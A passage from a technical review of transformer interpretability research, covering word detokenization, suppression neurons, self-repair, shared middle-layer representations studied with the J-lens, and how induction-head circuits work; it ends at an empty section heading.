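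For the pairs that share a last piece, they copied the attention output at that position from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. Copying it in Llama 2-7B's second layer moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the word in the successful run, more than copying any other single component. Copying any component before the second layer had no effect, because no information from the first piece had yet reached the last position. This agrees with the description of the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

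For the pairs that share a first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore transmits a signal that depends on the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. In a control, the same patch between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on a matched measure. Early attention therefore probably does not do this for all phrases.

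The attention signal is small. Three of the layer's 32 heads accounted for most of it, and the vectors they wrote pointed only slightly towards the embedding of the complete word. As Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output by a factor rising from 0 to 1, the quality of the rebuilt word rose smoothly, from a similarity of 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude that the MLP does not look the word up in a discrete memory, contrary to what Kaplan and colleagues suggest. The experiment supports this only weakly, since adding a growing fraction of a retrieved vector could also produce a smooth response.

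Longer words take more layers, but not in proportion to their length. The residual stream at the last position carried enough information to close 80% of the gap by the third of 32 layers for two-piece words, and by the seventh for six-piece words. Each intermediate piece passes information to the next within a window of two or three layers. Corrupting all the intermediate positions together did more damage than corrupting each one separately did in total, which indicates that these positions partly substitute for one another.

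The same division of labour appeared in all 12 models tested, but at different depths. Models that encode positions by rotating queries and keys, so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens, closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers. Models that add a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10 layers. Parameter count, number of layers, tokenizer and training text did not separate the two groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can find the previous token in one step when it has direct access to distance, but they have not tested this. Detokenization therefore happens at a shallower relative depth in Llama models than in GPT-2.

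The experiment can't cover words that the tokenizer always splits, including many names and technical terms, because there is no single-token version to compare them with. The model may assemble these words in the same way, but this method can't measure it.

### Promoting and suppressing tokens near the output

The evidence for the last two stages comes mainly from individual neurons. Multiplying a neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues did, gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. For most neurons, the effects are small and spread over many tokens. In a 2024 study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues picked out neurons with strong effects on a small set of tokens. A prediction neuron raises the scores of its set, such as words ending in "-ing", and a suppression neuron lowers them. The method finds both types automatically from the distribution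 of a neuron's effects, which has a few extreme positive values for a prediction neuron and a few extreme negative values for a suppression neuron.

Lad and colleagues applied this classification to all 16 of their models. Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and became more common, until suppression neurons overtook them in the last few layers. The peak share of these neurons in a layer varies by model family, from at most about 3% in GPT-2 to about 10% in Pythia and up to a quarter in Phi. Because the classification uses only weights, it shows what a neuron would do if it fired, but not when it fires or whether its contribution changes the answer.

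Attention heads can also suppress tokens. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in GPT-2. If earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, a copy-suppression head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's score. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, such a head could counteract a tendency to repeat "love". This only makes sense late in the network, because the head responds to a prediction that earlier layers have formed.

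Suppression can also make a prediction less sharp. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's unreleased Chinchilla family and found that late MLPs often lowered the score of the token the model ranked first. If the other scores stay the same, this makes the model less confident. The finding fits poorly with a stage that only removes irrelevant alternatives. The latest version of Lad and colleagues' paper, published at NeurIPS in 2025 as *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the fourth stage "residual calibration", which allows for adjustments in both directions. Its abstract also presents the four stages as a "hypothesis" for interpreting depth, where the June 2025 abstract had "framework".

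### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found these late MLPs while investigating why two measures of a layer's importance disagreed. A layer's direct effect is how much its output, sent straight to the unembedding, raises the score of the model's top token. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers. This is surprising because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output.

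To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. When they ablated the middle layers where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

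Two different mechanisms produce this result:

- Another component takes over. It contributed little in the intact model and contributes more after the ablation, as layer 20 did.
- A component that used to cancel part of the removed output stops cancelling it. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later MLP, reacting to that head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head removes the subtraction as well, so the score falls by 0.3 and not by 1.0.

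The main source of compensation changes with depth. After ablations of earlier attention layers, much of the compensation came from later attention layers, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the score. Researchers had suggested that models learn such redundancy from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

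Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads rather than an entire layer's attention, and used ordinary text rather than a narrow sample of factual prompts. They tested several open models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the ablation fails to remove. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head.

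Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. An ablation usually makes the stream shorter, which reduces S to a smaller value S′ and enlarges all the remaining contributions. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × direct effect

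assuming that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own. Take an original score of 12, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The score changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so normalisation alone hides nearly half of the head's contribution. In the real models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, and warn that this figure is rough.

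The effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the smallest Pythia model tested, replacing its output with zeros shortened the residual stream vector on every token examined, while replacing it with output from other text did so on 91% of them. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers, which amounts to using zeros. A change in the final scaling factor multiplies all token scores by the same amount, so it can't by itself change which token ranks first or affect their top-1 results. It does change the probabilities, so it can affect their KL divergences.

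MLP neurons account for some of the rest. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons in the last layer often provided much of the compensation, frequently by suppressing the correct token less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, any given neuron was among the ten most important in at most 16% of cases.

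A harmless deletion therefore has several possible explanations. The layer may have contributed nothing on that text. It may have contributed to the answer, with another layer compensating after the deletion, or later layers may normally cancel its contribution. Top-1 agreement cannot distinguish these cases, but recalculating the later layers' direct effects, as McGrath and colleagues did, can to some extent. Each head in Rushing and Nanda's models had a substantial direct effect on only a small share of tokens. A layer could likewise be essential for a small share of tokens while its deletion barely changes a score averaged over a million.

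It is unclear why models repair damage that they never meet in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward redundancy. Rushing and Nanda give some evidence for another idea, iterative inference, in which the stream holds a current guess and each layer reduces the remaining error. A later layer can then correct an error that an earlier one would otherwise have handled. They found heads that contribute less when their own output is already present in the stream, as this idea predicts. However, they also mention informally that induction heads and heads that copy the previous token do not seem to be repaired, which counts against the idea. The loss from an ablation may be a better guide to the function of such heads than to that of components that are repaired.

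### Interventions on attention and MLPs

Deleting a layer removes both its attention heads and its MLP. Experiments from 2026 that intervened on them separately showed a less orderly progression than four successive stages. In the models with learned absolute positions, Busigin and Pinter copied MLP outputs from failed runs into successful ones and found that this did the most damage in the middle of the network. The MLPs there are still assembling words, although the four-stage account assigns that region to feature engineering. Even in Llama 2-7B, where most of the assembly happens in one layer, attention and the MLP carry out different steps within that layer.

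In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed attention from a chosen layer onwards in a GPT-style model and left the rest of the computation running. Their main intervention blocks information from other positions but keeps the path through which the current position produces its output. Starting the suppression at a later layer generally changed the predictions less. They interpret this as two overlapping regimes, in which attention first brings in information from the context and MLPs then mainly refine each position separately. This broadly agrees with McGrath and colleagues' finding that compensation shifts from attention to MLPs with depth.

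Some of the trend results from the test's design, because suppression that starts later removes fewer attention layers. It is more informative that the decline differed between tokens in the same prompt, with some predictions no longer depending on further attention at a depth where others still did. Nishikawa and colleagues therefore treat the point at which a prediction settles as a property of the token as well as the layer.

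Similar stages also appear in models that do not process language. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six transformers that predict missing labels in tables of data. They found blocks of similar layers, and less pronounced versions of the stages that Lad and colleagues described. The table models' layers were highly redundant, but swapping them did more harm than it does in language models. These models have no split words to reassemble, so blocks of similar layers are not by themselves evidence of detokenization or any other linguistic function.

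Differences between tokens also make average curves harder to interpret. If half the predictions in a text became certain at layer 8 and the other half at layer 24, average entropy would fall in two steps, even though each prediction settled in one. If the settling points were instead spread evenly between those layers, the average would decline smoothly and look like one gradual stage. Lad and colleagues average entropy over tokens at each layer, so their curves can't show whether individual predictions follow the same pattern as the average.

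## Middle layers and representations shared across tasks

A sentence and its translation share few tokens, so layers near the input have to process them differently. If middle layers represent meaning more than wording, the representations of the two sentences should be more similar there. Similarly, two tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming its currency, might use one internal representation of the country or a separate one for each task.

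### One concept in several languages

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to the Llama 2 models, whose training text was mostly English. Some of their prompts gave a few French words with Chinese translations and left the last translation blank. Early layers showed no recognisable answer. Middle layers favoured the English word for the right concept, although the prompt contained no English, and the last layers switched to Chinese. They proposed that middle layers use a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, rather than concluding that the model translates into English.

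Lindsey and colleagues found more direct evidence of sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and studied its answers with attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. Features for smallness and for the relation "opposite" were active in all three languages. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select "large", "grand" or "大". When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used.

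They also recorded which features were active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers and small in the first and last layers, and it was larger in Haiku than in a smaller model.

The J-lens gives every token a vector at each layer, the direction that tends to make the model output that token. In their 2026 study of the lens, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same antonym in Chinese. At intermediate layers, the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the lens vectors for these words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long).

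This is better evidence for a shared concept than for the model thinking in English. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, points out that the vectors for an English word and its Chinese equivalent may largely coincide. If so, swapping "big" for "long" would also move what the Chinese words share with the English ones. English tokens may also have longer unembedding vectors, which would push them up any ranking.

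### Three blocks of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens vectors of different layers to find where the middle begins and ends. They took 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so L38 means 38% of the way through the model.

At each layer, a table K records how similar the lens vectors of every pair of words are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the tables of two layers A and B:

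CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together leaves its table unchanged. Two layers therefore score 1 if their word vectors are arranged in the same way relative to one another, even if the two sets of vectors point in different directions.

The layers fell into an early block covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short late one. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle block a workspace, after a theory of conscious access in the brain, though they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Four other measures changed at about the same depths:

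| Measure | Before about L38 | L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
| How strongly the lens favours a few tokens over the rest | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| How often the same top token recurs at nearby positions | Near chance | Most often | Falling towards chance |
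| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

The third measure bears most directly on abstraction, because the topic of a passage stays the same over many tokens while the current word and the next one change at every position. The edges of the workspace are approximate, since sampling only 25 layers makes a gradual transition look abrupt. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the late boundary by inspecting these curves, and acknowledge that they have no principled definition separating the workspace from the output layers.

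### A blend of two countries

All these measures depend on the J-lens, which can miss content in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks may therefore be artefacts of the method, so they ran an experiment whose main measurement does not use the lens.

They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

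(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

where α rises from 0 (country B only) to 1 (country A only). At every layer, they measured how far the activation at that position lay along the line from the pure-B activation to the pure-A activation. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to the mixture, so an input with 40% of A produced an activation about 40% of the way towards A. From L38 onwards, the activation stayed near one end until α reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. At even mixtures, the middle-layer activations were close to one country in some sentences and to the other in the rest.

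The jump is good evidence that the model's processing changes near L38, but weaker evidence that earlier layers hold nothing the model could put into words, because when the input was an unmixed country name, the J-lens began to show that name after a few layers, well before L38. The experiment doesn't independently support the boundary at L92, since the responses remained equally sharp to the end.

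### Few vectors with wide effects

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much lens content a layer holds by approximating each activation as a sum of lens vectors with positive weights. They added vectors until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors in the middle block and almost none in the first third of the model. The vectors accounted for less than 10% of the activations' variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained.

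Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far appeared near the top of the lens in at least one middle layer, but only one or two did in any single layer. When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The lens was apparently picking up the category and listing its members. When the list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the top of the lens after one word.

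This small share of variance strongly affects the model's answers. In one test, the model silently chose an item from a category and then named it. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each item from the model's activations and split it into a part made of lens vectors, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part for another item's brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

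Researchers tested whether tasks share representations by replacing the lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same replacement produced China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this method produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly present before the replacement. The model may therefore represent small numbers elsewhere, or in directions that don't match single tokens.

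Some tasks use the same information without using its lens representation. When the representation of "Spanish" was replaced with that of "French", the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was about as prominent in the lens for all these tasks, so its presence did not show which of them depended on it.

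Gurnee and colleagues looked in the weights for a reason that so many tasks can use lens vectors. They fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of its output with the output for random directions. In the middle block, lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large. The directions that individual neurons write stayed near the random level throughout. Some of this difference may come from the lens itself, which selects directions that later layers respond to, and the next MLP is in one of those layers. The test also presents each direction alone, whereas an MLP normally receives it mixed with everything else in the residual stream.

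A small group of attention heads copies lens content between positions. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the top 1% of middle-block heads, ranked by how strongly they do this. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens remained, compared with 86% when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions (2% for random heads).

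### Suppressing the lens content

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues ran 14 tasks while removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They excluded any token the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt intermediate content and not the answer.

Even the version that covered the most layers barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgements and extracting answers from a passage. Performance on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because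 the written steps replaced the intermediate results that it could no longer hold internally.

Without this content, the model did much worse on some tasks, including open-ended trivia, where many questions require only a single fact, but not on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. This may depend more on whether the model has to produce an answer or only recognise one than on how difficult the question is. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, simplifies these results when it says that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues distinguish flexible from automatic processing, but they cannot yet predict which a new task will require.

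### Replications and exceptions in open models

Other researchers can check these claims on open models, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* provides lenses for 36 of them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication of several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. In some of its two-step prompts, patching the final answer worked about as well as patching the intermediate concept, which makes it harder to tell the two steps apart.

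The reviewer's team also found unusually abstract content in Qwen. The model's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous text, such as the line break after a line of verse. Soon afterwards, the lens showed "song" or "poem". Steering the model away from the "what does it mean" phrases made it worse at working out the context, though the team considers the finding preliminary.

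*An exploration of the J-lens*, an unfinished forum post, found the same three blocks in an open model, Gemma-4-31B, with the first boundary at layer 25. But its author concluded that the similarity among the early layers was spurious. The strongest directions in those layers each slightly raised the scores of a huge number of tokens, most of which never appeared in the author's sample of text. CKA treats a change in the score of a token that the model would never output as equal to a change in the score of a likely one. The author suspects the same problem in Anthropic's models but could not test it. If the problem does occur there, the early layers are less similar to each other than they appear, but the transition in the country experiment is unaffected.

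Elie, in *J-space, open models*, reports three blocks of layers in Qwen3-1.7B and tests whether a change in the middle block influences the output for longer than a change elsewhere. An AI agent ran most of these experiments and wrote most of the text. In windows of 128 tokens, the influence of a change to a middle layer hardly faded between 12 and 96 tokens later. In windows of 4,096 tokens, it faded steadily, and the influence of changes to early layers lasted longer. This counts against reading the middle block literally as a workspace where the model holds information over time.

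A more serious exception is that the lens can leave out almost all the information that determines a model's decision. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied arithmetic problems in which Llama-3.1-8B is shown a value and either adopts it or does not. The paper swapped parts of the activation in layers 19 to 30 between runs with different outcomes. Swapping the part made of lens vectors left the adoption rate almost unchanged at 45–47%, while swapping everything else reduced it to zero. The result was the same with anywhere from 5 to 200 lens vectors.

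Comparisons between models do not single out the middle either. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed lens vectors for 1,456 words in 23 open language models from five families. Similarity between models of different families, measured with a version of CKA corrected for chance agreement, rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 at a relative depth of 87%. The unembedding matrices alone scored 0.64, so the output vocabulary does not fully explain the agreement in late layers. However, the late layers, where similarity was highest, are also where each model's lens vectors approach its output directions.

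Murphy and Brostow also showed that these arrangements carry over to a different kind of task. They fitted a rotation between the lens vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and those of a model that answers questions about images. They then subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the image model's activations on a photo of a dog. The model identified the animal as an elephant, even though they had not used either vector to fit the rotation. Similar transfers worked with image classifiers trained without text, so paired captions cannot be the only source of the match.

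### High dimension and compression in the same layers

Geometric studies examine the whole activation, not just the part that a lens decodes. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng et al., 2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in five open models. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which points can vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three-dimensional space. The estimate peaked in a span of central layers, and the representations there were the first to transfer well to other language tasks.

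In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean and colleagues compared layers as sources of text embeddings, which are vectors used to classify, group or search texts. Across 32 tasks, middle layers often beat the last layer. This fits the last layer's role in predicting the next token, since a review's next word may reveal little about whether the review is favourable. Simple information about a text's topic is enough for many embedding tasks, so the result does not establish that the best layer is the most abstract one.

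Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in *Attention sinks and compression valleys in LLMs are two sides of the same coin*, studied a drop in the entropy of middle-layer representations, which they call compression. Here entropy measures how evenly a prompt's token vectors spread over different directions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. They traced the drop to massive activations, in which the vector at the first token becomes extremely long.

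A peak in dimension and a drop in entropy can occur in the same layer. If ten token vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, each direction has a tenth of the total squared length, and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the first vector becomes 100 times as long, its direction has 99.9% of the squared length, and the entropy falls to about 0.01 bits, although the other nine vectors have not changed. Cheng and colleagues estimated dimension from the vectors at the last position across many texts, so an enormous vector at the first position does not enter their estimate.

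Looped models, which pass the stream through the same block of layers several times, provide evidence that compression isn't what makes middle layers useful. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four of these models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Linear probes were most accurate on science questions when applied to the middle layers, much as in ordinary models, but the looped models did not show consistent compression. Blayney and colleagues think compression was inconsistent because some of the models normalise the stream itself, which prevents massive activations.

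In several of these models, each pass through the block repeated a sequence of stages resembling that of an entire ordinary model. A layer's role therefore depended more on its position within the pass than on how many layers had run before it. For example, an early layer in the third pass could act like an early layer in an ordinary model.

Measurements of dimension and entropy do not directly test the claims about the workspace. Lens vectors account for under 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5, so measurements of the whole activation mostly reflect the remaining variance.

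### Abstract content in a model trained on an artificial grammar

Nobody can list all the hidden variables that a model should infer from natural text. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses an artificial grammar whose hidden variables are known. Each sentence starts from one of eight root symbols. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the next level, and three rounds of expansion produce a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The model sees all but the last token and has to predict it without being shown any of the higher-level symbols.

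The difficulty is local ambiguity. Suppose "a b c" and "b c" are both valid groups. A sentence ending in "a b c" might end in the larger group, or in the smaller one after an "a" that belongs to something else, and only the rest of the sentence shows which.

The inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible prediction. For each stretch of text and each hidden symbol z, it computes

inside(z) = P(the stretch | z)
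outside(z) = P(the rest of the sentence, z)

The inside pass works upwards from the tokens, combining short stretches into longer ones. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to discard groupings that only looked valid locally. Dividing each outside value at the final position by the sum of those values gives the probabilities for the missing token.

Parley trained GPT-2-style models with 6 and 12 layers and measured their loss, the average error in nats, on sentences in which every symbol expands into three. Early in training the models used only the preceding two tokens. Their loss settled near a value that Parley derived from the grammar:

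ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

Here v = 8 is the number of symbols at each level, and f = 1/4 is the fraction of possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. The total is about 1.21 nats, of which 0.52 comes from confusing groups of two with groups of three. At this point, only the first few layers improved the prediction.

The loss then fell in steps as the models came to represent higher symbols. By the end of training, linear probes could read the highest symbol Parley tested, one level below the root, from about the middle layer onwards in both models. Prediction of the final token kept improving through the second half of the layers. This matches an inside pass in the first half and an outside pass in the second, but Parley did not intervene on the hidden symbols to test whether the later layers use them.

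The arrangement was different when the training sentences had a fixed structure, in which every symbol expanded into three and the grouping was unambiguous. A three-layer model reached the best prediction for one level of rules after its first layer, for two levels after its second and for all three after its last, with no separate phase of refinement. With variable structure, Parley could not get a three-layer model to reach the best possible loss, even by making it wider and training it for longer. In these models, the position of the most abstract information depended on both the structure of the training data and the network.

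## Induction heads, a circuit that needs two layers

If a text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again, an induction head raises the score of B. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, a model can predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" occurs. The induction head finds B using information that another attention head wrote in an earlier layer. The two heads are therefore a simple case for checking whether later layers build on what earlier layers computed.

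The rule works whatever A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens, where knowledge of real text doesn't help. The model reads a random sequence twice. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's score (copying). A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention to the correct position, so the highest possible score is 1.

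### The sequence A B C A, step by step

This example uses a model with a three-token vocabulary and two layers, each with one attention head and no MLP. Its residual stream has three groups of three coordinates. The first group holds the current token, with A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The second group is for the previous token and the third is for the prediction, and both start at zero. The text begins with a start token whose vector is all zeros.

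1. The head in layer 1 attends from each position to the one before it and copies the first group there into the second group here. At B it writes (1, 0, 0), which means "preceded by A".
2. The head in layer 2 forms its query from the first group, multiplied by 4, and its keys from the second group. At the final A the query is (4, 0, 0). The dot product with B's key is 4, and with every other key it is 0.
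3. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights. B gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), or 93%.
4. The head's values are the first groups of the positions it attends to. Their weighted average is (0.03, 0.93, 0.02), which the head writes into the third group. The unembedding reads that group as scores for A, B and C, so the model predicts B.

| Token | Current-token group | Previous-token group after layer 1 | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
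|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.7% |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.7% |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 93.2% |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.7% |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.7% |

The head finds the position by matching the token before it, regardless of what B is, and then copies B from that position.

The factor of 4 is enough for five positions but not for a long text. With 999 positions that don't match, a score of 4 would give B only 5% of the attention, while a score of 12 would give it 99%. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) builds an induction circuit by hand and sets the average score for a match to 12.

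### Why one attention layer is not enough

Without the head in layer 1, the previous-token group stays empty, and a key can depend only on a position's own token and its place in the text. For example, A B C A should continue with B, and A C B A should continue with C. If the remaining head does not use position, B gets the same attention score from the final A in both texts, and so does C, so the head produces the same output for both and must be wrong for at least one. A head that always attends two tokens back would get both right, but it would fail if the distance between the two As changed.

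One layer could in principle do the task with several heads, each covering a different distance. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that the size of a one-layer model has to grow at least in proportion to the number of tokens in the sequence.

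The proof uses communication complexity, which counts how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input. In one form of the argument, the text is made of pairs, each a marker followed by a random bit. One marker is A and the rest are blanks. The text ends with another A, so the correct continuation is the bit after the earlier A. Alice knows all the bits, and Bob knows where the earlier A is. In a single attention layer, each position's key and value depend only on that position, so Alice can add up her tokens' contributions to each head and send Bob the totals. Bob then adds his own tokens' contributions and computes the answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so a message that always works must carry as many bits as there are pairs. The totals can carry that much only if the model has more heads, wider heads or more precise numbers as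 the text gets longer.

A second layer removes this obstacle. Layer 1 writes Bob's markers into the positions that hold Alice's bits, so Alice can no longer compute layer 2's keys alone.

### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguished three ways in which one attention head can use another's output:

- Query composition: the later head's query reads what the earlier head wrote, which changes what the later head looks for.
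- Key composition: the later head's keys read it, which changes which positions match.
- Value composition: the later head's values read it, which changes what the later head copies. Two heads linked this way act like a single head that moves information in two steps.

The circuit above uses key composition, because the information that A preceded B enters the match through B's key. The query and the value come directly from embeddings.

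Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different route in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each absolute position to the stream. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position vector. The induction head uses this vector in its query, shifted one position forward, and so attends to the token after the previous occurrence. In A B C A, the earlier head would copy the vector for position 1 to the final A, and the induction head would attend from there to position 2. This route uses query composition and isn't available to models that keep position information out of the stream.

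In masked diffusion language models, induction heads need earlier heads to supply information for both the query and the key. These models generate text by repeatedly filling in masked tokens, and they can attend in both directions. The token to predict is hidden, so the query can't come from its embedding. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only models of this kind and ordinary ones with the same architecture. In the diffusion models, some first-layer heads copied the previous token and others copied the next token. Later heads then compared the neighbours of the mask with the neighbours of each candidate position. The largest contribution to the attention score came from the same first-layer head supplying both the query and the key.

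The circuit worked about equally well whether the earlier example came before or after the mask. One-layer models of both kinds scored near zero on the test. When the mask's left neighbour supported one answer and its right neighbour supported another, the diffusion models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and ablating either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the other answer. With only the left side visible, the two-layer diffusion model gained less from repetition than its ordinary counterpart (2.23 nats against 3.46), so its advantage comes from seeing both sides. Nobody has yet shown that large diffusion models, which also have MLPs, use the same circuit.

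### The circuit inside a trained model

Fittschen and colleagues analysed the induction circuit of a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters, trained on 100 million words of English. Two previous-token heads, in layers 1 and 4 (counting from zero), supplied most of the key of an induction head in layer 5. Ablating both reduced that head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01. This is direct evidence for key composition, because the score measures where the induction head attends.

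The worked example took for granted that a head can attend to the previous position. This model encodes position by rotation, turning each pair of coordinates in its queries and keys at its own speed. If the query and key are otherwise the same at every position, the score for two positions a distance Δ apart is

score(Δ) = Σ Aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ)

where θₚ is pair p's rotation per position, Aₚ its strength and φₚ an adjustable shift. Setting φₚ equal to θₚ makes every term largest at a distance of one. The head therefore needs something constant to read, and embeddings differ from token to token. The constant came from the MLP in layer 0, whose output has a large part that is the same everywhere. Setting that output to zero reduced the layer-1 head's previous-token score from 0.99 to 0.03, while replacing it with its average left the head intact. "Two heads" is thus a simplification. In this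 model the circuit also needs an MLP below them.

To check that the circuit holds no knowledge of language, Fittschen and colleagues wrote one by hand into a randomly initialised model, using a few measured statistics but none of the trained weights. Its induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. After training on 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for a model that inherited the trained layers and 88.4 for one that started from random weights. The inherited layers' advantage almost vanished by 300 million words, because a model that starts from random weights soon forms its own induction heads.

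### The bump in training loss

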